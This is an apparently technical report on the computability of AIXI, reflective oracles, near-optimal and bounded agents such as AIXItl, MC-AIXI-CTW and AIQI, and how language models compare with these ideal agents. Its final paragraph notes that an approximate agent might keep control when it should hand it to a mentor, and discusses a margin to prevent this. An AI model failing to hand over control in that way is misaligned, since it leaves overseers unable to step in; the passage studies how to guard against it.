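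The convergence theorems also do not cover agents that use different oracles. Proving convergence for such agents would need a condition that is weaker than requiring each oracle to be able to estimate the other's answers, but that still ensures every agent learns to predict the others. It is easy to ensure this in one direction, because agent A's oracle can store all of the answers of agent B's oracle in its completion of L. A can then learn to predict B, but B is not guaranteed to learn to predict A.

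A counterexample would be a repeated game and two reflective oracles with which Bayesian agents never come close to equilibrium. The left-or-right game with mismatched oracles is an obvious candidate, but the agents would have to keep failing to match. If B kept going right, A would notice and go right too. Both might switch at once and fail to match again, but if their moves followed any computable pattern, both would eventually learn it. A counterexample therefore needs agents whose moves never settle into a computable pattern.

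## How far from computable are AIXI and the reflective agents?

No program can compute AIXI or a reflective oracle. But a program can produce guesses that converge to a reflective oracle's answers, or to the actions of an agent whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. Nothing indicates when the guesses have settled. It is still unknown whether such guesses can converge to AIXI's exactly optimal actions under the most natural definition of value.

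### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes-or-no questions by how many alternating uses of "there exists" and "for all" it takes to state them, starting from facts that a program can simply check. Whether a program has halted by step k is such a fact, and four questions built on it illustrate the first two levels:

| Question | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program halt? | There exists a step by which it has halted | Σ₁ |
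| Does it run forever? | For all steps, it has not halted by then | Π₁ |
| Does it run forever on some input? | There exists an input such that, for all steps, it has not halted by then | Σ₂ |
| Does it halt on every input? | For all inputs, there exists a step by which it has halted | Π₂ |

A question is at level Δ₂ if it has both a Σ₂ form and a Π₂ form. The levels Δ₁, Δ₃ and so on are defined in the same way.

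To rank a number such as M(x), we ask whether it is greater than a given fraction q. Lower semicomputable numbers are at Σ₁, because M(x) is greater than q exactly if its rising approximations exceed q at some stage. Estimable numbers are at Δ₁ and limit-computable numbers are at Δ₂. If a program's guesses converge to "yes", then there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", and for every stage there is a later "yes". These are the Σ₂ and Π₂ forms of the same fact. Above Δ₂, no ordinary program's guesses always converge to the right answer.

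Solomonoff's M is in Σ₁, but its forecasts are in Δ₂. Leike and Hutter proved that the forecasts are no lower in the arithmetical hierarchy in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). Leike gives a shorter proof by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. It could then extend a string until M gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 0, append a 1, and repeat. Such an extension always exists, because after enough 0s M gives another 0 a probability above 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, so the probabilities M gives to its successive bits should approach 1. But M gives each appended 1 a probability below 1/2, and there are infinitely many of them, which is a contradiction.

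### Why exact ties matter

An agent needs to know which action has the highest value. Under the formula for AIXI given at the start, the value of each action is limit-computable, so we can compute estimates that converge to it. If one action is better than the others, its estimate eventually stays the highest. But if two actions are both worth 0.5, their estimates may keep crossing forever, and then we never settle on one action.

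Leike and Hutter show how hard it can be to recognise a tie. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, the agent's observations specify a program. Action β then gives a reward of 1 forever. Action α does the same if the program halts on a hidden input, and gives no reward otherwise. The hidden input is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on.

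The value of α is the total probability of the inputs on which the program halts. This equals 1, the value of β, only if the program halts on every input. An agent that prefers α in a tie therefore takes α exactly when the program always halts. Whether a program always halts is a Π₂ question but not a Δ₂ one, so no algorithm's successive outputs can converge to this agent's action in every case. If the program fails to halt only on input 20, α is worse than β by less than a millionth.

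An agent that accepts a loss of 0.001 has a much easier task. Inputs from 10 onwards have a total probability of 2^(−10), which is less than 0.001, so the agent only has to find out whether the program halts on the first ten inputs. Its guesses about these ten questions eventually stop changing.

The same idea works in general. A program can keep its current choice of action until another action's estimated value is higher by more than a fixed margin. Once all the estimates are close enough to their limits, the program can switch at most once more. The small losses this margin allows add up over successive decisions, but with a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.001 per decision keeps the agent's value within 0.01 of the optimum. This is why near-optimal agents are limit-computable even when optimal ones are not.

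Near-optimal agents may still have to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to an ordinary mixture ξ. The special environment behaves like ξ until the observations specify a program. From then on, α gives 1/2 forever, while β gives 1 forever if the program halts and otherwise leads to the end of the world. If the program halts, β is better by at least

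1/2 × (1 − 1/2) − 1/8 = 1/8,

and if it doesn't, α is better by at least 1/8. Any policy whose value is always within 1/9 of the optimum must choose correctly, so its actions reveal whether each program halts. A program can still approach such a policy by guessing α until it sees the specified program halt.

The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning its shortfall goes to zero on average over time. They start from Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores for a whole effective horizon whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a shrinking threshold, and otherwise maximises expected reward. They replace the exploring and reward-maximising policies with near-optimal versions. The result holds in every computable environment, provided the agent's horizon does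 not grow too fast.

### Futures in which the world ends

AIXI's level also depends on how it treats the probability lost when a program stops producing output. Hutter's original definition for an agent with an infinite horizon adds up the expected rewards in histories that last until step m, then lets m grow without limit. Rewards in a history that ends therefore don't count, even if the agent has already received them. Leike calls this the iterative value. The recursive value, which this report has used so far, counts every reward received before the end.

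Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of α is 0, so the agent takes β and receives a hundredth of the reward α would have given.

The iterative value is also harder to approximate. Because rewards are never negative, the recursive sum can only grow with the horizon m, so a program can approach it from below. The iterative sum can shrink as more histories end, and expressing that it stays above a given number requires a "for all" over horizons followed by a "there exists" over stages of the approximation. This puts the iterative value at Π₂. If the environment is certain to continue forever, the two values agree.

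The main bounds, with ε as the permitted loss of value, are:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is estimable and never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| Knows its environment, which is lower semicomputable | Δ₃; not Δ₂ for some environments | Δ₂; not Δ₁ for some environments |
| AIXI with recursive value | Δ₃; not Δ₁ | Δ₂; not Δ₁ for some universal machines |
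| AIXI with iterative value | Δ₄; not Δ₂ for some universal machines | Δ₃; not Δ₂ for some universal machines |

Leike and Hutter prove that under the iterative definition of value, neither AIXI nor its near-optimal versions are limit-computable. Under the recursive definition, they prove that near-optimal versions are. The usual summary, that AIXI is not limit-computable but near-optimal versions are, combines results from these two definitions. For exact AIXI under the recursive definition, they show only that no program computes it, which doesn't rule out limit-computability, where a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. If there were a universal machine for which no two actions ever had exactly equal value, its AIXI would be limit-computable under this definition.

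### Building a reflective oracle in the limit

The fixed point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists without giving any way to approximate one. Leike found a search that does, for programs that output 0 or 1:

1. List all possible queries in a fixed order.
2. At level k, consider tables that give each of the first k queries a probability of receiving the answer 1. Each entry is a multiple of 2^(−k). There are 729 such tables at level 3 and about 10^30 at level 10.
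3. Run the programs named in these queries for k steps each, using the table to answer their calls. Abort a run if it calls a query that isn't in the table. Also abort it with a small probability at each call, to allow for rounding in the table. The output probabilities are then lower bounds on what the programs would do with any full oracle that the table approximates.
4. Check the table. If a program's lower bound for outputting 1 is above the query's threshold p, the entry must be 1. If its lower bound for outputting 0 is above 1 − p, the entry must be 0.
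5. Look for a table at level k + 1 that passes the same check and changes no old entry by more than 2^(−k−1). If there is none, go back and try a different table at an earlier level.

The contrary program, which does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for it, shows why the search sometimes has to go back. Suppose its query is among the first three on the list and the program takes ten steps to finish. At level 3, the program hasn't finished, so any entry passes the check, and the search might choose 1. After that, the entry can change by at most 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8 in total. At level 10, the program finishes, and the only entry that passes the check is 1/2. The search can't reach 1/2 from 1, so it has to return to level 3 or earlier.

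The search never runs out of tables, because at every level, rounding the answers of any true reflective oracle gives a table that passes the check. Each level has finitely many tables, so the first table eventually stops changing, then the second, and so on. The entries in the final sequence of tables converge, because the permitted changes halve at each level.

The limit is a reflective oracle. If a program using it outputs 1 with probability above p, the lower bound rises above p once k is large enough, and the entry is 1 from then on. The same argument works for 0. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to any finite alphabet and to their stricter definition of a reflective oracle.

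At level 3, the contrary program's entry is 1, with no sign that the search will later replace it with 1/2. There is no general rule for how long to wait, because a contrary program could use such a rule, just as it could use a halting test, to work out the oracle's answer and make it wrong. An agent that relies on this search therefore has to act on guesses that may still change, and in a world with traps it may fall into one before the search corrects the guess.

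### Where the reflective class lies

If the oracle is limit-computable, so is every policy in the reflective class, including exact best responses. Ties do not make best responses harder to compute here, because the oracle may answer at random when two actions are equally good.

The measures computable with such an oracle therefore lie between two familiar classes:

estimable ⊂ reflective ⊂ limit-computable.

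Both inclusions are strict. The dominant mixture ζ is reflective but not estimable, and the policy that plays heads at step n exactly when the n-th ordinary program halts is limit-computable but not reflective.

### How much lower can the levels go?

Wyeth has asked exactly where AIXI lies in the hierarchy and whether it is complete for some level. A problem is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and a program can translate every other problem at that level into it. Both questions remain open. With the recursive value, AIXI is above Δ₁ and no higher than Δ₃. The answer may depend on the universal machine, since most of the lower bounds use machines built specifically to prove them.

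The exact level of near-optimal AIXI is also open. With some universal machines, near-optimal AIXI solves the halting problem, but nobody has shown that it does with ordinary ones. The proof that no program computes AIXI doesn't settle this, because it shows only that departing from the policy would gain at least the prior weight of one environment, which may be smaller than ε. The proof does rule out a computable agent whose loss shrinks to zero, because the loss would eventually fall below that weight.

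Wyeth's third question is how low in the arithmetical hierarchy a reflective oracle can be, and a short argument partly answers it. Suppose a program could approach all of an oracle's answer probabilities from below. Whenever an approximation rose above 0, this would show that the query's threshold was no higher than the completed probability q. The program could therefore approach q from below for every output and, since these probabilities sum to 1, estimate each of them to any precision. A program could then estimate its own output this way and do the opposite, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out approaching the answer probabilities from above. No reflective oracle is therefore at Σ₁ or Π₁, and the lowest level available is Δ₂.

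Oracles within Δ₂ can differ in strength. The 1972 paper by Jockusch and Soare also contains the low basis theorem, which appears to apply to the search through tables. It would give a limit-computable reflective oracle that is "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs that can read its table of answers is no harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs. Such an oracle would be strictly weaker than a halting oracle.

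AIXI's level is difficult to determine partly because the hierarchy was designed for yes-or-no questions, while values and probabilities are real numbers. Even Leike's classification of real-valued functions needs a small repair. A program that approaches a number from above can eventually confirm that the number is less than q. The negation of "less than q" is "greater than or equal to q", but Leike's definition uses "greater than q".

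*The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, which Wyeth posted in June 2026, announces an introduction to this subject written with Hutter. It also covers functions with real inputs. Wyeth explained to a reader that AIXI's value combines Solomonoff's forecasts through sums and products, so it matters whether such operations raise the level in the hierarchy. They are usually simple enough that analyzing AIXI doesn't require the full theory. The results for real inputs also assume extensionality, which normally means that the output depends only on the number, not on the approximations that represent it. Wyeth isn't sure that this assumption is necessary.

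### Another predictor at the same level

A further question is whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) studies which computability classes have universal priors. The argument that M is not estimable, applied one level up the computability hierarchy, also shows that no limit-computable predictor can do well against all the others, so the comparison has to use some other standard.

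Wyeth's August 2026 post, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, presents a serious alternative. It proves that a mixture of all estimable probability measures can be limit-computable, which Hutter and Muchnik (2004) had conjectured to be impossible. Wyeth developed the algorithm with Ebtekar and Hutter.

No program can filter out all the programs that fail to define a probability measure, so the new algorithm keeps every program and repairs the faulty ones. It treats each program's outputs as narrowing intervals for the probabilities of strings, and adds these intervals one at a time as long as some probability measure fits them all. At each stage, it chooses the fitting measure that gives as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order.

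For example, suppose a program first puts the probability of starting with 1 between 0.69 and 0.71, then puts the probability of starting with 0 between 0.39 and 0.41. No measure fits both intervals, so the algorithm stops at the first interval. The rule then gives probability 0.31 to an endless string of 0s and 0.69 to a 1 followed by endless 0s.

If a program defines a measure, the intervals converge to it and the repair changes nothing. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds only finitely many intervals and ends up with a simple measure that fits them. Both cases give an estimable measure, though nobody can always tell which case applies. The algorithm then mixes the repaired programs, using weights such as 1/(n(n + 1)).

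Like M, the new mixture dominates every estimable measure. Unlike the new mixture, M can be approached from below by a program, but this advantage may not matter much because prediction uses the forecasts, which are only limit-computable for both. The new mixture has no missing probability, so an agent built on it would not have to decide how to value the end of the world. The two predictors are not equivalent, since one outperforms the other on some infinite sequences.

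Hutter and Muchnik studied a closely related mixture whose forecasts converge to the true probabilities on every sequence that passes all the standard computable tests of randomness, whereas for some universal machines, M's forecasts fail to converge on some of these sequences. Wyeth expects the algorithm to work for this mixture after a change of weights, but leaves the details to be checked.

Wyeth argues that the new mixture weakens the case for M as the one natural universal prior. Using the mixture in an agent would remove the difference between the iterative and recursive values. But two actions could still be exactly equal in value, so finding an exactly optimal action could still be harder than finding one within ε of optimal.

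## Can these agents be built with bounded computing power?

Researchers have built simplified versions of AIXI that learn small games on an ordinary computer, but these consider far fewer hypotheses than AIXI does. Agents that reason about equally powerful agents are harder to build with bounded computing power. A computer can compute a reflective oracle's answers to a limited set of queries, but nobody seems to have found a wide class of bounded agents that can all learn to predict one another and respond optimally.

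### AIXItl

The guesses that converge to near-optimal AIXI can take any length of time to settle. Hutter's AIXItl, the variant that the Gödel prior disables, instead uses only programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per decision. Before the interaction starts, it searches all proofs up to some length for programs that provably never overestimate their value. For each decision, it runs them all and follows the one with the highest estimate.

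The proof search happens only once, but each decision takes up to about t · 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, or about twelve typed characters, and each program runs for a millisecond, one decision takes about 10^27 seconds, which is 3 billion times the age of the universe.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. But this guarantee compares the programs' estimates, not the rewards they would obtain. Suppose one program would achieve a value of 0.9 but its estimate is only 0.3, while another would achieve 0.5 and its estimate is 0.4. AIXItl follows the second because its estimate is higher. AIXItl also excludes any program without a short enough proof, even a good one.

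### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2011, Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces both AIXI's mixture and its planning with fast approximations. It approximates the mixture with context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. One tree might use only the last bit, while another also uses the bit before it whenever the last bit is 1. For each context, the tree counts how often a 0 or a 1 has followed.

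The algorithm mixes the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, giving more weight to smaller trees, much as Solomonoff's prior favours shorter programs. There are 5 trees of depth 2 or less, 677 of depth 4 or less, and 458,330 of depth 5 or less. But the trees share their branches, so the algorithm updates only the counts along one path, and the computation grows in proportion to the depth.

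MC-AIXI-CTW plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It samples possible futures from its predictor, tries promising actions more often, and then chooses the action with the best results. It learned to play tic-tac-toe, a version of Pacman, and three-card Kuhn poker without being told the rules.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The agent's hypotheses can't use anything that happened further back than the depth of the trees, so none of them matches an opponent that keeps learning from the whole game. The agent's own behaviour also depends on the whole game, so none of them matches a copy of the agent either.

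### Predicting returns instead of the world

AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW both learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Many practical systems are instead model-free, meaning that they learn directly which actions lead to high rewards. In February 2026, Kim and Lee introduced AIQI, the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in environments as general as AIXI's. It makes each decision as follows:

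1. For each action, a Bayesian mixture predicts the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps. It predicts the return only to the nearest of M levels below, so with ten levels, a return of 0.537 counts as 0.5.
2. The agent averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, to get an estimate for the action.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

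The agent learns each return only after a delay, because the return depends on later rewards. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors in rotation, where N is at least H. With N and H both equal to 4, the predictor for step 21 learns from the returns that began at steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The last of these covers steps 17 to 20, so it is complete by step 21.

AIQI never plans, but it can still learn long sequences of good actions. Let Δ be the difference between the best possible value and the agent's value, and let δ be what the agent could gain by changing only its next action. Kim and Lee show that

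Δ now ≤ δ now + γ · (expected Δ one step later),

where the expectation assumes a particular next action. Applying this repeatedly shows that Δ is small if δ is small at every step along the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, keeping δ below 0.001 keeps Δ below 0.01.

This argument also requires the agent's estimates to be accurate after actions it would rarely choose, which the random exploration ensures. Kim and Lee prove that the same exploration makes Self-AIXI, which plans only one step ahead, nearly optimal without the disputed "reasonable off-policy" assumption. An agent on the island would sometimes jump into the water at random and learn that it swims once it is there.

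The main theorem guarantees that, for any ε greater than 0, suitable settings make AIQI's value eventually stay within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. When ε is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the theorem's settings are 1,000 levels, returns over 66 steps, 104 predictors and an exploration rate of 0.1%. In a game, several AIQI agents eventually reach an ε-Nash equilibrium and stay there, even if they don't know the rules. Thompson samplers have a weaker guarantee, because they may keep leaving equilibrium forever.

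The theorem requires a grain of truth. AIQI's returns depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictors, so the predictors have to include hypotheses about themselves. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to satisfy this condition, so the agent in the theorem isn't computable.

Like other agents that never stop exploring, AIQI is vulnerable to traps. If it has two actions and one is always fatal, an exploration rate of 0.1% gives it less than a 1% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

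AIQI can also misjudge actions when it learns from another agent's demonstrations. Suppose a task has two steps. Doing both correctly gives a reward of 1, starting correctly and then making a mistake gives 0, and starting any other way gives 0.3. After starting correctly, a clumsy demonstrator gets the second step right only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting correctly yields 0.15 on average, so it prefers to start another way. AIXI would learn the rules from the same demonstrations and do both steps correctly. AIQI would discover its mistake only by acting for itself.

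Kim and Lee also tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context-tree weighting. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three tasks, running each experiment eight times:

| | Rock, paper, scissors against a biased opponent | Kuhn poker | Finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps ahead that both agents consider | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| AIQI-CTW's return levels | 9 | 9 | 13 |
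| MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations per decision | 200 | 200 | 40 |

AIQI-CTW earned more for the same computing time in all three, since it spends no time simulating futures. Kim and Lee plot the rewards but don't list them. To save time, they also gave MC-AIXI-CTW fewer simulations on the grid, and they note that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments therefore show that AIQI-CTW uses computing time more efficiently, but not that it learns more from each step. They also don't test the theorem, which requires more predictors than the experiments used.

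### Two programs that query each other

AIQI avoids modelling the world, but it still needs a reflective oracle, and no program can compute a full one. A computer can, however, compute the oracle's answers to the finite sets of queries that Fallenstein and colleagues turn into games. For these sets, each program's output probability is a polynomial in the probabilities of the oracle's answers, so finding a consistent oracle means solving a finite set of conditions.

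For example, program A queries twice whether B outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/3. It outputs 1 if both answers are 1, and 0 otherwise. Program B queries whether A outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to A's query, and y the probability that it answers 1 to B's. Each call gets an independent answer, so A outputs 1 with probability x² and B outputs 1 with probability 1 − y.

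If x were 1, A would always output 1. Then y would be 1 and B would never output 1, so x should have been 0. If x were 0, A would never output 1. Then y would be 0 and B would always output 1, so x should have been 1. The oracle must therefore randomise its answer to A, which it may do only if B's probability is exactly 1/3. This gives

1 − y = 1/3, so y = 2/3.

The oracle then also randomises its answer to B, which it may do only if A's probability is exactly 1/2. This gives

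x² = 1/2, so x ≈ 0.707.

An ordinary computer can act as the oracle for these two programs by answering at random with these probabilities. Since x is irrational, the computer can only approximate it, but it can do so to any precision we like.

A larger set of queries can take much more work. For each query, the oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0 or answer at random, so a direct search over n queries has to check up to 3^n combinations and solve a set of polynomial conditions for each. Two queries give 9 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The alternative is to find a Nash equilibrium of the game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct, which has ten players for A and B. They don't say how long this would take for larger sets.

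### Oracles with a time limit

An agent that may meet any opponent needs an oracle that can answer more than a short list of queries. The Alignment Forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* therefore considers oracles that answer correctly about every program that runs within a time limit, including programs that call the same oracle.

No computer could supply an oracle bounded in the obvious way, by the running time of the programs it must be right about. Suppose every query names a number n, and the oracle must be right about programs whose running time is at most some polynomial in n. A program can then run part of a long computation for n steps and, if it hasn't finished, query the oracle about the same program with 2^n in place of n. Starting from 10, the next two numbers are 1,024 and 2^1,024, which has 309 digits. Repeating this lets the program find the result of any computation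 that halts, however long it takes.

The post's solution is to never let the time limit increase from one query to the next. Only finitely many queries then fit within the limit, so a computer can in principle work out all the answers.

These oracles would still be very powerful. Suppose a puzzle consists of 100 yes-or-no choices. A program that guesses at random solves it with probability at least 2^(−100) if a solution exists and 0 otherwise. A program can therefore use one query, with a threshold of 2^(−101), to find out whether a solution exists. The post also argues that a chain of short programs could carry out any computation that fits in a limited amount of memory, with each program doing a few steps and passing its work to the next in a query. The agents that use the oracle may be fast, but computing its answers must be at least as hard as solving these problems.

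The post describes about two hours' work. A commenter found the argument about memory unclear and noted that the existence proof for such oracles wasn't rigorous, though they expected it to work. The post suggests that a reflective version of AIXItl is probably possible, but doesn't construct one.

### What is lost with bounded computing power

The unbounded reflective class is useful because it contains a mixture that dominates the whole class, it contains best responses to that mixture, and its agents converge to equilibrium. All three properties are hard to keep when computing power is limited.

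Without an oracle, no polynomial-time predictor can dominate all the others, for the same reason that M isn't estimable. Another polynomial-time program can run the predictor and always output the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. If programs are limited to l bits and t steps, a mixture of all of them does dominate them, but computing it directly takes up to about 2^l times as long as running one program. The mixture then exceeds the limit, and an agent that uses it may too. A time-limited oracle might make the mixture faster to compute, but nobody seems to have shown that it would fit within the limit.

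Two agents with the same time limit can't compute best responses by simulating each other, because neither can run the other to the end. Similarly, AIXItl can't consider a copy of itself, because it only considers programs that take at most t steps per decision, and it takes far more than that. An oracle query can replace the simulation, but the agent still has to plan over possible futures. With two actions and four percepts per step, there are 8^10, or about a billion, ten-step futures.

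The convergence theorems describe long-run behavior, but an agent with a fixed time limit will eventually be unable even to read its whole history. Its opponents may react to events it no longer takes into account, so it can lose its grain of truth.

Some narrow classes avoid these problems. For example, the class of grim trigger policies contains its own best responses and needs very little computation. But no wide class of bounded agents with all three properties seems to be known.

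### Do language models approximate these agents?

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares its ideal agents, which predict both their own actions and their percepts, with language models. A language model predicts the next token, which may be part of its own action or part of what it observes. A model trained on records of agents that predict one another can forecast their actions without simulating them, which avoids the infinite regress. When its forecast is poor, it can reason explicitly for a few rounds about what each agent expects the other to do. This adds no information, but the extra computation may bring the forecast closer to the ideal one.

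AIXI Labs thinks today's systems already look more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learning, and its founders call language models the best known approximation to AIXI. If efficient algorithms with proofs existed for such general environments, the lab would prefer to study those. But it considers requiring algorithms to be fast in the worst case too restrictive, since AI has generally succeeded by learning shortcuts that work well without such guarantees.

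The comparison between language models and ideal agents is imperfect because they learn differently. An ideal agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses and updates it on one continuous history. Developers train a language model on many separate episodes by gradually adjusting its parameters, and the trained model can then also learn from the text in its context. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that getting neural networks to reliably approximate ideal prediction is an open problem. It also predicts that any practical approximation will lack a grain of truth, and leaves open whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

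Developers also don't usually plan with the trained predictor. They train it further with model-free reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever worked in the past and may fail when other agents are changing too. Because this training is model-free, language models seem closer to AIQI than to AIXI, although AIQI predicts its returns explicitly. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor altogether.

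Even a very accurate predictor can mislead an agent that plans with it. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies a predictor that closely matches an ideal mixture on its training data. Suppose somebody pulls a lever in only one of every 1,000 training episodes. An agent that always pulls it may face a prediction error up to 1,000 times the average error in training. If nobody pulled the lever in training, the average training error puts no limit on the agent's error. An agent that seeks high rewards is likely to choose the actions whose rewards the predictor overestimates.

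The possible error can be even larger if the agent's true environment has a low prior weight. A weight of 2^(−20) can increase it by another factor of about a million. Suwandi proves that the two factors multiply in infinitely many computable environments. But the second factor disappears if the agent hasn't yet seen anything that distinguishes its environment from the others.

Suwandi also points out that training a model on whole transcripts doesn't guarantee that it will predict the effects of actions well. Joint AIXI's predictor has the same weakness.

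Small errors can also affect safety. Some proposed agents hand control to a mentor when the value they expect is too low, and an approximate version might keep control when the ideal agent would hand it over. A margin can prevent this. If the ideal agent hands over control below 0.5 and the approximate agent's estimates are never off by more than 0.05, the approximate agent can hand over control below 0.55 and never miss a case. But a bound on the average training error doesn't guarantee such accuracy after every history, and Suwandi shows that the possible error grows as the history becomes rarer in the training data.
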